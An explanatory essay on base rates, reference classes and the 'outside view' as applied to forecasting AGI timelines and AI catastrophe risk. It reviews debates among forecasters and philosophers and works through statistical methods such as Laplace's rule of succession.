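# Reference classes, base rates and the outside view in forecasting AI

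## Base rates, reference classes and the meanings of "outside view"

A base rate is how often something has happened in a group of similar past cases, which forecasters call a reference class. If 30 of the last 100 bridges of some type ran over budget, the base rate of overruns is 30%, and that is a sensible first guess about the next bridge before anyone has looked at the plans. Insurers and doctors work this way. Over the past two decades people have tried to do the same for artificial intelligence. They want to know when machines will match people at virtually every cognitive task (artificial general intelligence, or AGI), whether economic growth will then explode, and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. None of these things has happened yet, so forecasters have to take base rates from other kinds of cases, and much of their disagreement is about which cases to use.

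### The textbook committee

The best-known illustration comes from curriculum design rather than AI. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he put together in Israel in the 1970s to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making. About a year in, with an outline and a couple of chapters done, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers clustered around two years, and all fell between one and a half and two and a half. He then asked Seymour Fox, a dean of education and the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said, with some embarrassment, that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average.

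A few minutes earlier, Fox had written down roughly two years himself. He knew the history of the other teams but hadn't connected it with his forecast. The team discussed it briefly and carried on as before. The book took eight years. By then Kahneman had left the country and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody used the book.

The two-year guess is an inside view, a forecast built from the details and causes of the case at hand, which here were the chapters already written and those still to go. Fox's second answer supplied an outside view, a forecast taken from a reference class. The class was other teams writing a curriculum from scratch, of which 40% failed and the rest took seven to ten years. Kahneman treats the outside view as a baseline, the guess you'd make knowing only what category the case belongs to, and adjusts from there. To guess the height of a woman from New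 York, he starts with the average for women in the city, then goes up a bit on learning that her son plays center for his high-school basketball team.

It's a good story but weak evidence, because Fox was recalling an unstated number of teams and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast a fluke. He argues more generally that a well-chosen reference class indicates roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes shows that the inside view isn't even close. Experiments on forecasters test that claim better than one textbook project does.

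In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department, Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) explain why detail misleads planners. They point out that a building opens on time only if the materials arrive, the workers don't strike and the weather holds. Each failure is unlikely, but the chance of at least one can be large. With ten independent hazards at 5% each, it is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), and planners rarely sense that the risk is so high. The record of past buildings already includes delays from strikes and storms, and from problems nobody would have thought to list.

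In 1977, Kahneman and Tversky distinguished "singular" information about the case from "distributional" information about similar cases, and an internal approach from an external one. Kahneman and Lovallo used the modern names, "inside view" and "outside view", in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993). They used the textbook story to illustrate a wider habit among decision makers of treating each problem as unique and neglecting the statistics of the past. They defined an outside view as one that ignores the details of the case and does not try to predict how the project will unfold.

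In practice most forecasters have both kinds of information, and Kahneman and Tversky gave a recipe for putting them together. Suppose a publisher's gut feeling is that a manuscript will sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. The publisher now has to judge how good such gut feelings are. If he could pick the better seller out of two manuscripts 80% of the time, a rough measure of his accuracy is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfection. The corrected forecast keeps that fraction of the distance from the average:

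4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

A publisher should forecast 4,000 for every book if he has no skill, and use his intuitive estimate if his skill is perfect. Kahneman and Tversky suggested this as a way to improve practice and said that nobody had yet evaluated it systematically.

### Why AI is a hard case

The procedure needs comparable past cases and some idea of how accurate earlier intuitive estimates were. A forecaster asking when AGI will arrive has neither, because there have been no earlier AGIs.

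Kahneman and Tversky called some prediction problems "essentially unique". Their examples, the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukemia, closely resemble the AI questions. On such problems the expert has only the details of the case to go on. They added that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant statistics, because the distribution that matters is of outcomes in the distant future.

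They got around this by changing the question. It may be impossible to compare the costs of developing two novel products, but one can still compare the percentages by which the projects went over budget. Someone who wants to estimate England's share of the world market in a futuristic kind of urban transport can instead ask about England's share across many advanced technologies, adjust for the long-term trend, and then ask how transport is likely to compare with the others.

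Most attempts to find base rates for AI do something similar. There are no past AGIs to count, so these attempts use figures that can be measured, such as how long hard scientific problems stayed open, how often a new technology sped up the growth of a whole economy, or how many wars and pandemics killed more than some share of humanity. The figures are real enough, but it's doubtful whether AI belongs among the cases they describe. The classes also have little in common with each other, unlike the teams Fox remembered, which had all been doing the same job. A steam engine, a plague and an unproved conjecture resemble AI in different ways, and each suggests a different forecast.

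Many AI questions have a good reference class. To predict whether a new data center will open on schedule, for example, forecasters can compare it with other data centers. Finding a good reference class is hard mainly for the questions people care about most.

### How the term spread

People readily use the outside view when the subject is AGI, which is odd if a unique event leaves the forecaster with only the details. *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021) opens with someone's argument that because no one has ever seen an AGI takeoff (a rapid climb in AI ability once machines reach human level), any attempt to understand one must rely on outside-view considerations. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had earlier written up the research on what makes forecasters accurate, thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would need a stock of past takeoffs to work.

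One reader defended the remark by arguing that, without any past takeoffs, causal models of a takeoff are even less reliable than reference classes. Kokotajlo replied that models often work fine in new situations, and gave the first Moon landing as an example. The example is weaker than it seems, because the engineers could rely on centuries of well-tested physics, and nobody has a theory of AI takeoff of that quality.

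His larger complaint was about the word itself. Drawing on what he called a fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations, he listed what people around him meant by "outside view". The community in question was effective altruism, where a good deal of the argument about AI forecasting has taken place. The main entries, each with an AI example, were these:

- Reference class forecasting in the original sense. Tom Davidson's work on when transformative AI might arrive uses four reference classes.
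- Trend extrapolation. AGI would send gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, shooting upwards, so extend the historical curve and see when that happens.
- Averaging several methods by intuition. A forecaster finds one model of AI timelines compelling but gives it only half the weight, to be on the safe side.
- Bias correction. People who think AI is a big deal are more likely to join the community in the first place, and expecting AGI soon is one reason to think so, so move the date back.
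- Deference. Take the date from a survey of AI experts, or from what financial markets seem to expect.
- Distrust of strange claims. All this talk about AI sounds like science fiction or a doomsday cult, so it probably isn't true.
- Bare priors. A prior is a probability held before a given piece of evidence comes in. An AI takeover seems like a rare and surprising sort of event, so its prior must be low, even though nobody has counted anything.

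Kokotajlo made a second list for "inside view", which overlaps with his list for "outside view". Following a trend is on the outside view list, but following it with an argument for why it's the right trend is on the inside view list. Deferring to a few trusted people is also on the inside view list, while deferring to many people is on the other. Ajeya Cotra's model, which forecasts transformative AI from the computing power needed to train it, is on both. It looks like an inside view compared with simply extrapolating economic growth, and like an outside view compared with taking the word of the head of an AI company.

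*Inside vs. outside view*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, lists two other senses of the terms. In one, the inside view is what you conclude from your own reasoning alone, and the outside view also takes into account that other people have reached different conclusions. In the other, the two views are a first-person and a third-person perspective on the same problem.

Kokotajlo's central argument is that loose usage does harm because these methods are not equally well supported. The studies that gave the outside view its good reputation were about reference classes, but people now treat the results as support for all the other methods too. Bias correction is his clearest example. The original lesson was that a reference class can correct a bias. Someone who adds ten years to an AGI forecast because AI enthusiasts are overexcited is relying on intuition instead of a reference class, and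 probably hasn't looked for biases in the other direction. The adjustment may still be reasonable, but experiments on base rates are not evidence for it.

Kokotajlo had a similar objection to a popular method, which is to take some outside views, add some inside views if you are an expert, and weight them all by intuition. People attribute this method to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran large forecasting tournaments. But Kokotajlo reads Tetlock as advising everyone, expert or not, to break a question into parts, start each part from a base rate, adjust cautiously, and then approach the whole question again from another angle.

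Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" still involved reference classes. This was an impression, and others in the same community reported that they'd hardly noticed a problem. His argument about misplaced credit doesn't depend on the figure, because it holds for any single forecast where "outside view" refers to something other than a reference class. He proposed permanently dropping both terms and naming the method instead, as in "I'm extrapolating this trend" or "I'm deferring to the markets". He didn't object to the methods themselves, and he thought even the distrust of strange claims has its uses.

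### Replies to Kokotajlo

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on AI risk, doubted that the ban would help. He expected people to relabel whatever they were doing as "reference class forecasting", and he proposed a strict test for telling a real reference class from an analogy.

*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) argues that dictatorship is more likely than not to return as the normal form of government, with automation as one possible cause. The argument relies partly on a base rate, since very few societies in history have been democracies. A reader, Michael Aird, pointed out that the essay could also have considered social trends that had already lasted a couple of centuries, and that it gave no examples or statistics on how often such trends continue. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, accepted that he had relied too heavily on one way of defining the reference class.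 With this essay in mind, he thought "the" was the worst word in "the outside view", and he took up Aird's suggestion that people say "an outside view" as a reminder that there are others.

Garfinkel also thought Kokotajlo's list was more coherent than Kokotajlo suggested. He roughly defined an outside view as any statistical reasoning that doesn't depend on a causal model of the thing being predicted, and nearly everything on the list fits that definition, including distrust of strange claims. For example, if a stranger hands you a flyer about a secret cancer cure made of entangled particles, you can dismiss the claim without knowing any physics, because weird claims on flyers, the reference class here, are almost always false.

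His AI example was an argument for early AGI that he had often heard a few years before. AI systems now seem about as intelligent as insects, the argument went, and computers have only recently matched insect brains in raw power. So human-level AI should arrive around when computers match human brains, which may be soon. Garfinkel noticed that people had compared AI to insects before. The roboticist Hans Moravec did so with the machines of around 1990, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that AI had reached roughly insect level in the 1970s. Rodney Brooks had spent part of the 1990s on a robotics program meant to go from insect-like to human-like intelligence. Garfinkel thought this history should have made people trust the new comparison less than they did.

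Another commenter objected that Bostrom's line reads like a quip, and Garfinkel agreed that the old cases count for less as the new comparisons become more rigorous. Three cases, one of them possibly a joke, are too few to establish a frequency. They are a useful warning against trusting a vague impression, but arguing from them is reasoning by analogy, and calling it an outside view makes it sound more reliable than it is, which is more or less Kokotajlo's point. In the same exchange, he said he was happy to discuss, one at a time, which methods people overrate and which they underrate, but knew of basically no evidence that sorting methods into inside and outside views works better than sorting them some other way.

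A later reviewer on LessWrong, a sister site where the post also appeared, thought the ban went too far. The reviewer argued that people constantly misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", yet those words still refer to something. The reviewer also noted that "tabooing" a word began as a temporary exercise, in which you stop using the word for a while to find out what you meant by it. On this view, it's enough to pause before saying "outside view", consider something more specific, and ask other people what they mean by it. Kokotajlo called this milder version very sensible but stood by the stronger one. He thought the difference between them depended on how the ban works in real conversations, and he suggested polling the community to find out. Another reader kept both terms to distinguish looking for patterns from looking for mechanisms, which the two lists do seem to track, without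 assuming that either is the better way to think.

Adopting Garfinkel's "an" takes no effort, and giving separate methods separate names takes very little. From here on, an outside view means a forecast taken from a reference class, and an inside view means one built from the details and causes of the case at hand. Extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and discounting strange claims are called by those names. A comparison with one or a few past cases, or with cases too unlike AI to yield a frequency, is called an analogy, even if it is a good one.

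## The reference class problem and whether AI has a valid class

Kahneman's curriculum expert compared the team with other teams writing a curriculum from scratch. He could just as easily have chosen Israeli government projects, books written by committees, or first-time textbook authors, each of which would have had its own record of delay. Any case belongs to many classes, and when their base rates differ, a forecaster can't tell from the rates alone which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it long predates the debate about AI.

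In *The Logic of Chance* (1876), the logician John Venn described the reference class problem as the reverse of a textbook exercise. A textbook problem starts with a series, say that eight out of ten men aged fifty live another eleven years, and the reader works out what follows for John Smith, who is fifty. In practice, people start with John Smith and have to find the series themselves.

### Two death rates for one man

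Suppose Smith wants life insurance for one year. He smokes, and he cycles to work. The insurer has records of 10,000 smokers his age, 120 of whom died within a year, and of 10,000 cyclists his age, 20 of whom did. (The figures are made up.) So Smith's risk of death is 1.2% if he is classed as a smoker and 0.2% if he is classed as a cyclist, and the break-even price of a $100,000 policy is either $1,200 or $200.

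Both rates are correct, but each describes a group, and the insurer wants to know about someone who belongs to both groups. There is no basis for averaging the rates to get 0.7%. Smoking may cancel out the benefit of the exercise, or people who cycle every day may be light smokers. If the two sets of records have 50 people in common, anywhere from none to all 20 of the cyclists who died could be among them, so the death rate for smoking cyclists could be anything from zero to 40%.

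Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who gave the problem its name, recommended "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled", a rule that Franklin (2010) discusses in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*. Here the narrowest class is the 50 smoking cyclists. But with 50 people the insurer can only record a death rate of 0%, 2%, 4% and so on. If the true rate is 0.6%, the records will show either no deaths or a rate of at least 2%, which is higher than the rate for smokers in general. The typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, against 0.1 for the 10,000 smokers. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so halving it takes four times as many, and every further detail about Smith makes the class smaller.

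Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, take this trade-off to its extreme with the example of a woman named Alice. An insurer that compares Alice only with people identical to her will find nobody. It has to include people who differ from her, and there are many ways to choose them, each with its own death rate.

If 50 people are too few, the insurer must use a wider class under Reichenbach's rule, but there are two, and neither contains the other. Reichenbach thought nobody should infer anything in such a case until they have more data on people who belong to both classes. Franklin illustrates the deadlock with Jones, a Texan philosopher in a world where 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires. Franklin calls the problem unsolved. He also amends the rule, because splitting smokers by the color of their front doors would make the class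 narrower but no better.

Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, shows that when the data on the narrower class are imprecise, one can often derive a precise estimate for it from the wider class. This helps when there is only one wider class, but Smith belongs to two, with different death rates.

Sometimes the information needed to resolve a conflict between reference classes is already in the example. Roth and Tolbert discuss a rodeo, a well-worn example in the philosophy of legal evidence, where 1,000 people attended and only 10 paid. Ten of those present are former Boy Scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three are Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he is classed as an attendee, a former Scout or a Canadian, and Roth and Tolbert ask what grounds anyone could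 have for preferring one figure. But their numbers imply that Alfred paid. If he hadn't, the 9 paying Scouts and the 2 paying Canadians would be 11 different people, and only 10 people paid. This follows from counting how the classes overlap, which the three rates alone don't show and which is the sort of extra information Reichenbach wanted.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide what people expect and do, not only those that define probability as a frequency. Someone who defines probability as a rational degree of belief, for example, still has to decide which evidence should determine that degree, and so has to choose between smokers and cyclists as the reference class.

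Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. The metaphysical problem is what Smith's probability of dying really is. Hájek dissolves it by making all probability conditional. Smith has one probability of death given that he smokes and another given that he cycles, and no further fact makes either the true one. The epistemological problem is which of these probabilities the insurer should use to set the premium, and Hájek concedes that it remains.

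### Statistical ways to choose a class

The reference class problem matters in court because each side's expert can pick the class that helps their case. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. She will compare herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, while the defendant will argue that she should be compared with other smokers because she smokes.

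Cheng's answer is that choosing a class is the same problem as choosing a statistical model. A class that is too narrow is like a curve that wiggles through every data point, which fits the noise and predicts badly. A class that is too broad is like a straight line drawn through curved data. Statisticians have formulas for striking a balance, and one of the best known is the Akaike information criterion:

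AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable quantities in the model and L is the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. A lower value is better, so adding a quantity is justified only if it raises ln L by more than 1. Suppose that none of the 50 smoking cyclists died. Giving them a separate death rate from the other 9,950 smokers raises ln L by only about 0.6, so by this criterion they should stay grouped with the other smokers.

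Nobody knows how to find the single best model, as Cheng acknowledges, so a formula like this only ranks the classes someone has proposed. That is enough for a court, which only has to decide between two parties.

Franklin prefers a simpler method, which is to find out which features of a case are correlated with the outcome and use the class of cases that share all of them. He applies it to Charles Shonubi, a heroin smuggler whose sentence depended on how much he had carried on seven earlier trips. The estimate came from the average for Nigerian smugglers caught at the same New York airport in the same period. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but nobody supposes that this feature has much to do with how much heroin a smuggler carries. Knowledge of which features are relevant comes partly from data and partly from common sense, which Franklin would have expert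 committees or cross-examiners scrutinize.

These methods work only if people choose the candidates in good faith. According to *Simplicity and the sub-family problem for model selection*, such formulas can't correct for overfitting when people design a model after seeing the data, or try a large number of models without a positive reason for each. Arguments about AI are prone to both problems, because there are dozens of possible classes and anyone who proposes one can easily see what forecast it will give.

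The most encouraging result is Roth and Tolbert's, which applies to people who make many predictions at once. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will be readmitted, and the models often disagree. The hospital can collect the patients for whom one model's prediction is well above the other's and check how many were readmitted. Whatever the rate, at least one model must be wrong by half the gap or more. The hospital corrects that model and repeats the process, and the overall error falls each time. In their illustration, about 34,000 cases are enough to bring two fairly good models within five percentage points of each other on 95% of patients.

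They state that this doesn't help with a single prediction. Two people who disagree about whether AI will cause human extinction can't collect the cases on which they disagree and check the outcomes.

### Reference class tennis

In June 2008 the economist Robin Hanson wrote a blog post taking an outside view of the "singularity", a sudden transformation of the world that many people expect from machine intelligence. He counted perhaps four earlier jumps to faster growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From these he extrapolated that the economy would double every week or two after the next jump. He also warned readers that people would make excuses for treating the next jump as an exception, because they enjoy showing off inside knowledge.

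Yudkowsky, who expected a single AI to move ahead rapidly by improving itself, replied the next day with a parable in which Plato insists that death is obviously like sleep, and that souls therefore live on in Hades. Hanson would have preferred a direct reply, and said he had only meant that outside views deserve as much attention as inside views and usually get less.

The LessWrong user "taw" used the same method to reach a very different conclusion. He put belief in the singularity in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", said that class had a historical success rate of zero, and dismissed the idea.

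Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, wrote that if he had to choose a reference class for self-improving AI, he would choose huge changes in how optimization happens, meaning how the world comes to contain well-designed things. He named two earlier changes, the appearance of life and the appearance of human designers alongside evolution. He would conclude from them that people who expect things to continue roughly as before end up looking absurdly cautious.

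He called this exchange of classes "reference class tennis" and complained that nobody can lose. If one AI suddenly races ahead, people will say afterwards that it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say it resembled the start of farming. If nothing happens, they will say the idea resembled the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

Taw's class is the easiest of the three to fault. Its success rate of zero depends on which beliefs he counted. Some physicists expected nuclear weapons years before anyone had built one, and some people foresaw something like the internet. If those count as beliefs in a new world, the success rate isn't zero, and if they don't, taw needs a reason to exclude them other than that they came true. The class also groups people by what they expected and ignores why, though the reasons for a belief surely have something to do with whether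 it comes true, which makes them relevant by Franklin's standard.

### Yudkowsky's test and Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky accepted that base rates can be useful. If a student had finished the last three assignments a day or two before the deadline and promised to finish the next one eight days early, Yudkowsky would bet on one day early. Experiments on people's plans for homework and Christmas shopping support this prediction. He compared such cases to drawing balls from a barrel, where after many draws you know what's in it even if you don't know how the balls got there.

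He bases his test for a real reference class on this view. The new case must resemble the past cases at least as much as they resemble each other, similar forces must be at work in all of them, and there must be many past cases. When the test fails, he prefers causal reasoning that leads only to weak and vague predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very fast.

The likeness requirement alone is too easy to meet. Animal brains, farming and the steam engine are so unlike each other that almost anything would fit among them, including AI. The same is true of Yudkowsky's own class, whose two members are also very different. The test therefore depends mostly on its demand for many cases with similar forces behind them, which both classes fail badly. A class with very different members can still be useful, but a forecast from it should have a very wide range, and four growth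 modes can't support a figure as precise as a week or two.

Hanson replied in the comments that it was unfair to describe him as trying to end the conversation. He said he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that his responses had gone well beyond projecting the next jump from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually try to end the conversation, but thought the 2008 post had done so by treating further argument as a sign of vanity.

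Hanson saw a continuum between outside views, which rely on surface features already known to be useful, and inside views, which rely on hidden features and longer chains of inference. His concern was how well grounded the abstractions are, so he thought anyone reasoning from "intelligence" and "self-improving" should look at how well those ideas had served the people who used them before. Two years earlier he had argued that comparisons get weaker as cases grow less alike, but that there is no sharp point at which they become worthless.

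Hanson is right about the edge, and his demand for a track record is fair, but it also applies to his own abstraction, "growth mode". Its track record is three or four jumps, and as far as anyone knows, no one used it to predict any of them in advance. Yudkowsky proposed instead to drop the labels, list the bare events, and see how much we can infer from them about the case at hand. He thought we could infer very little about self-improving AI from the invention of agriculture described this way.

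One defender of the outside view pointed out that observers have repeatedly expected a shortage to stop economic growth, including shortages of coal in the 1890s and food in the 1960s. The details looked convincing each time, but anyone who ignored them and looked at other twenty-year periods since 1800 would have correctly expected growth of 2% or 3% a year. Yudkowsky suspected cherry-picking. He said he usually heard people invoke the outside view to argue that something had never happened and so never would, and he gave his own list of examples, including powered flight, nuclear weapons, the Moon landing and the internet.

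The two lists don't really conflict, because the growth example is about a quantity that people had long measured, while Yudkowsky's examples are about whether someone would build a particular thing. The defender then argued that none of these inventions changed the long-run growth rate. That is a reasonable point about growth, but it doesn't help predict whether someone will build an AI that can do all of a person's work, or whether anyone will be able to control it.

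### Is human extinction by AI in a class of its own?

The dispute reached policy when people began quoting probabilities of extinction to governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that governments should disregard these numbers. They argue that a forecaster can persuade a skeptic only by counting past cases, deducing the answer from a reliable theory, or asking for trust in a personal judgment. They think all three fail here, and that counting fails because there is no reference class.

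They add that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no forecast has a uniquely correct class. Past tosses of a coin are a very good guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is good enough for business. Past cases are a weaker guide to geopolitical events, and much weaker still to human extinction by AI. They consider three classes that people have tried: extinctions of animal species, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths. They think none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it.

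No one has observed a civilization-ending asteroid impact either, but astronomers can extrapolate from smaller ones. Nobody has a comparable way to extrapolate from small AI failures to human extinction. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. Physics and data from nuclear tests then give an idea of how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture.

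The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, is more optimistic about finding reference classes for unusual events. He saw that a Greek exit from the eurozone belonged with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced changes of currency, although it looked unique in 2015 because no country had ever left. He would say much the same of the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

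Tetlock shows that a new event can still belong to reference classes, but that was never in doubt, and his three classes for one Greek exit raise the reference class problem again. His example is workable because those classes contain the right sort of outcomes. Some negotiations failed and others succeeded, and a forecaster can count both. The classes for human extinction from AI mostly record other things, such as the extinction of the dodo or changes in Manchester wages. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly reply that Tetlock's hardest cases are still far less unusual than this one.

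Their concession weakens their conclusion, however. If similarity fades gradually, a distant class should count for little, but not necessarily for nothing. A class can also help with one part of a question. The record of animal extinctions can't show whether anyone will build a superintelligence, but it may be some evidence of how species fare when a more capable one arrives. The overall estimate would still be limited by its weakest part.

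Narayanan and Kapoor call these forecasts "unusable" rather than just "very unreliable" because they hold that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to the same forecasts as an academic exercise. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, this also undermines their own claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase it. They promise to argue for that claim elsewhere, and answer the general point by saying that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict others. That may be a good political principle, but it provides no evidence that the risk is low.

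### "AI is different"

People who worry about AI also say that it has no precedent, and use this to dismiss reassuring base rates. One critic complained in 2026 that this makes their position impossible to refute. According to the critic, they answer any historical evidence by saying that a superintelligence lies outside the sample, and any practical obstacle by saying that enough intelligence will get around it. Because nobody has specified the future system, they can also claim that it differs from past technologies in whatever way they need. The critic thought this explained how people who share the same facts can reach estimates of 1% and 50%.

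The complaint that "AI is different" is unfalsifiable is fair if the argument stops there, but not if someone explains what the difference is and what should follow from it. One commenter replied that electricity, television and the telephone didn't automate all mental work, but that nobody had a clear account of how they could have. AI has a much more obvious mechanism for doing so, which makes the history of those technologies weak evidence about whether it will. The same commenter was willing to use past technologies to predict how fast AI will spread through the economy. This is a claim about which features are relevant to which question, as Franklin's method requires, and evidence about what AI systems can do counts for or against it.

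The critic also argued that predicting an unprecedented system by reasoning alone should be harder than explaining past events. Even with full archives, historians still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists about how much the internet added to output. This is a good reason for modesty about any detailed story, including reassuring ones. But the critic also said that arguments of the form "this time is different" have a poor forecasting record. That claim brings back the dispute over reference classes, because it relies on another class, whose members nobody has counted.

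Narayanan and Kapoor use AI's lack of precedent to reject high estimates of the risk, while the people this critic had in mind use it to reject low ones. Both can be right, because if AI has no close precedent, history provides no strong support for an estimate of either 25% or 0.1%.

### Belief and plausibility in place of one probability

A single probability is a poor way to express that situation. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses an alternative from the mathematical theory of evidence. Its example is estimating the chance of rolling a star on a six-sided die when you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

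There are three sensible answers. You have seen three of the six sides, one with a star and two blank. The one star you know of gives evidence of 1/6 for a star, which Lohn calls Belief. Since two sides are blank, at most four could have a star, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you judge only by the sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3. Belief and Plausibility differ because you haven't seen the other three sides.

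Applied to AI, the method has an expert divide a total of 1 among certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C/(C + N). Lohn takes a study in which a group of people concerned about AI put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25 and a group of skeptics put it at 0.001. These figures are 250 times apart, yet both groups could have the same Belief:

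| | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

On these numbers, the two groups would agree on the case for catastrophe but not on how much evidence there is against it. Lohn doesn't claim the groups thought this, and nobody had asked them how much they thought they didn't know. Their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ. The concerned group cited the precedent of more intelligent species driving others extinct, and the skeptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

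The method is harder to rely on when an analyst combines experts, because the result depends on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst chooses. Lohn supposes that two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's total is ignorance, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32, higher than either started with, because each has some independent evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other, and two rules are popular for handling the contradictions. Dempster's rule discards them and rescales what is left, which gives a Belief of 0.042. Yager's rule counts them as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

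Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange results and that the new numbers are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. The formula for probability also gives a result of 1 when an expert has a little evidence for catastrophe and none against (say C = 0.2, N = 0 and I = 0.8), a figure no such expert would accept.

Lohn's scheme lets a forecaster record doubts about a reference class, though it doesn't choose the class. Lohn shows how an analyst can discount an expert who is only 30% reliable, and the same arithmetic works for a base rate. If a class of past cases suggests a 20% risk, but the forecaster gives it only a 30% chance of being relevant to AI, the split changes from 0.2 for, 0.8 against and no ignorance to 0.06 for, 0.24 against and 0.7 ignorance. The probability is still 0.06/0.30, or 20%, so anyone who has to use a single number is no better off. But a policymaker who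 sees all three numbers also learns that most of the total is ignorance.

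## Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

A base rate for AGI can also come from the record of attempts to build it. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 researchers had gone 64 years without success. The observed frequency of success is 0/64, or 0%, and it would also have been 0% after one year. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that this method is flawed because it ignores the possibility that anyone will ever build AGI.

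### Three answers to zero out of 64

The oldest remedy is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on every day so far. He assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start (a uniform prior). The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after n failures each value of p gets a weight of (1 − p)ⁿ. The weighted average of p is the chance that the next trial succeeds:

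∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

The same answer follows without calculus. Let p be a random number between 0 and 1, draw another random number for each trial, and count the trial as a success if its number is lower than p. After n failures, p is the lowest of n + 1 numbers, so the next trial succeeds only if its number is lower than all of those. The chance that the newest of n + 2 random numbers is the lowest is 1/(n + 2).

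After s successes in n trials, the rule gives (s + 1)/(n + 2), as if one success and one failure had been seen before the trials began. Statisticians call these imaginary results virtual observations. Harold Jeffreys proposed a different prior, with more weight near 0 and 1, which suits events that are either almost certain or almost impossible. His prior adds half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, so after n trials with no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 0.5/(n + 1).

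The "rule of three" gives an upper bound on p without requiring a prior. The bound is the value of p at which n failures in a row would have a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Failures so far | Plain frequency | Laplace | Jeffreys | Upper bound from the rule of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 30% |
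| 64 | 0 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.3% |

(The approximation is rough for small n. The exact bound after 10 failures is 26%.)

Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior give estimates of the annual chance of AGI, while the rule of three gives only an upper limit. After 64 years of failure, that limit is still high, at about 4.6% a year, which would mean a 53% chance of AGI over the following 16 years. The record is also consistent with a chance of zero, so any forecast narrower than this range has to get its precision from the prior.

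### Years, months and researchers

These formulas require a number of trials, but history isn't naturally divided into trials. Suppose someone at Dartmouth had used Laplace's rule to forecast the next ten years. With one trial a year, the forecast would have been a 91% chance of AGI within the decade. With one trial every two years it would have been 83%, and with one a month, 99%. The answers differ because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however short the trial is.

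The choice of trial length matters less after a long run of failures. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials after n failures is m/(n + m + 1). When n is large, this is close to m/(n + m), which is the same whether time is counted in months or years. At the end of 2020, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 was 16/81 with yearly trials and 192/961 with monthly ones, or about 20% in both cases.

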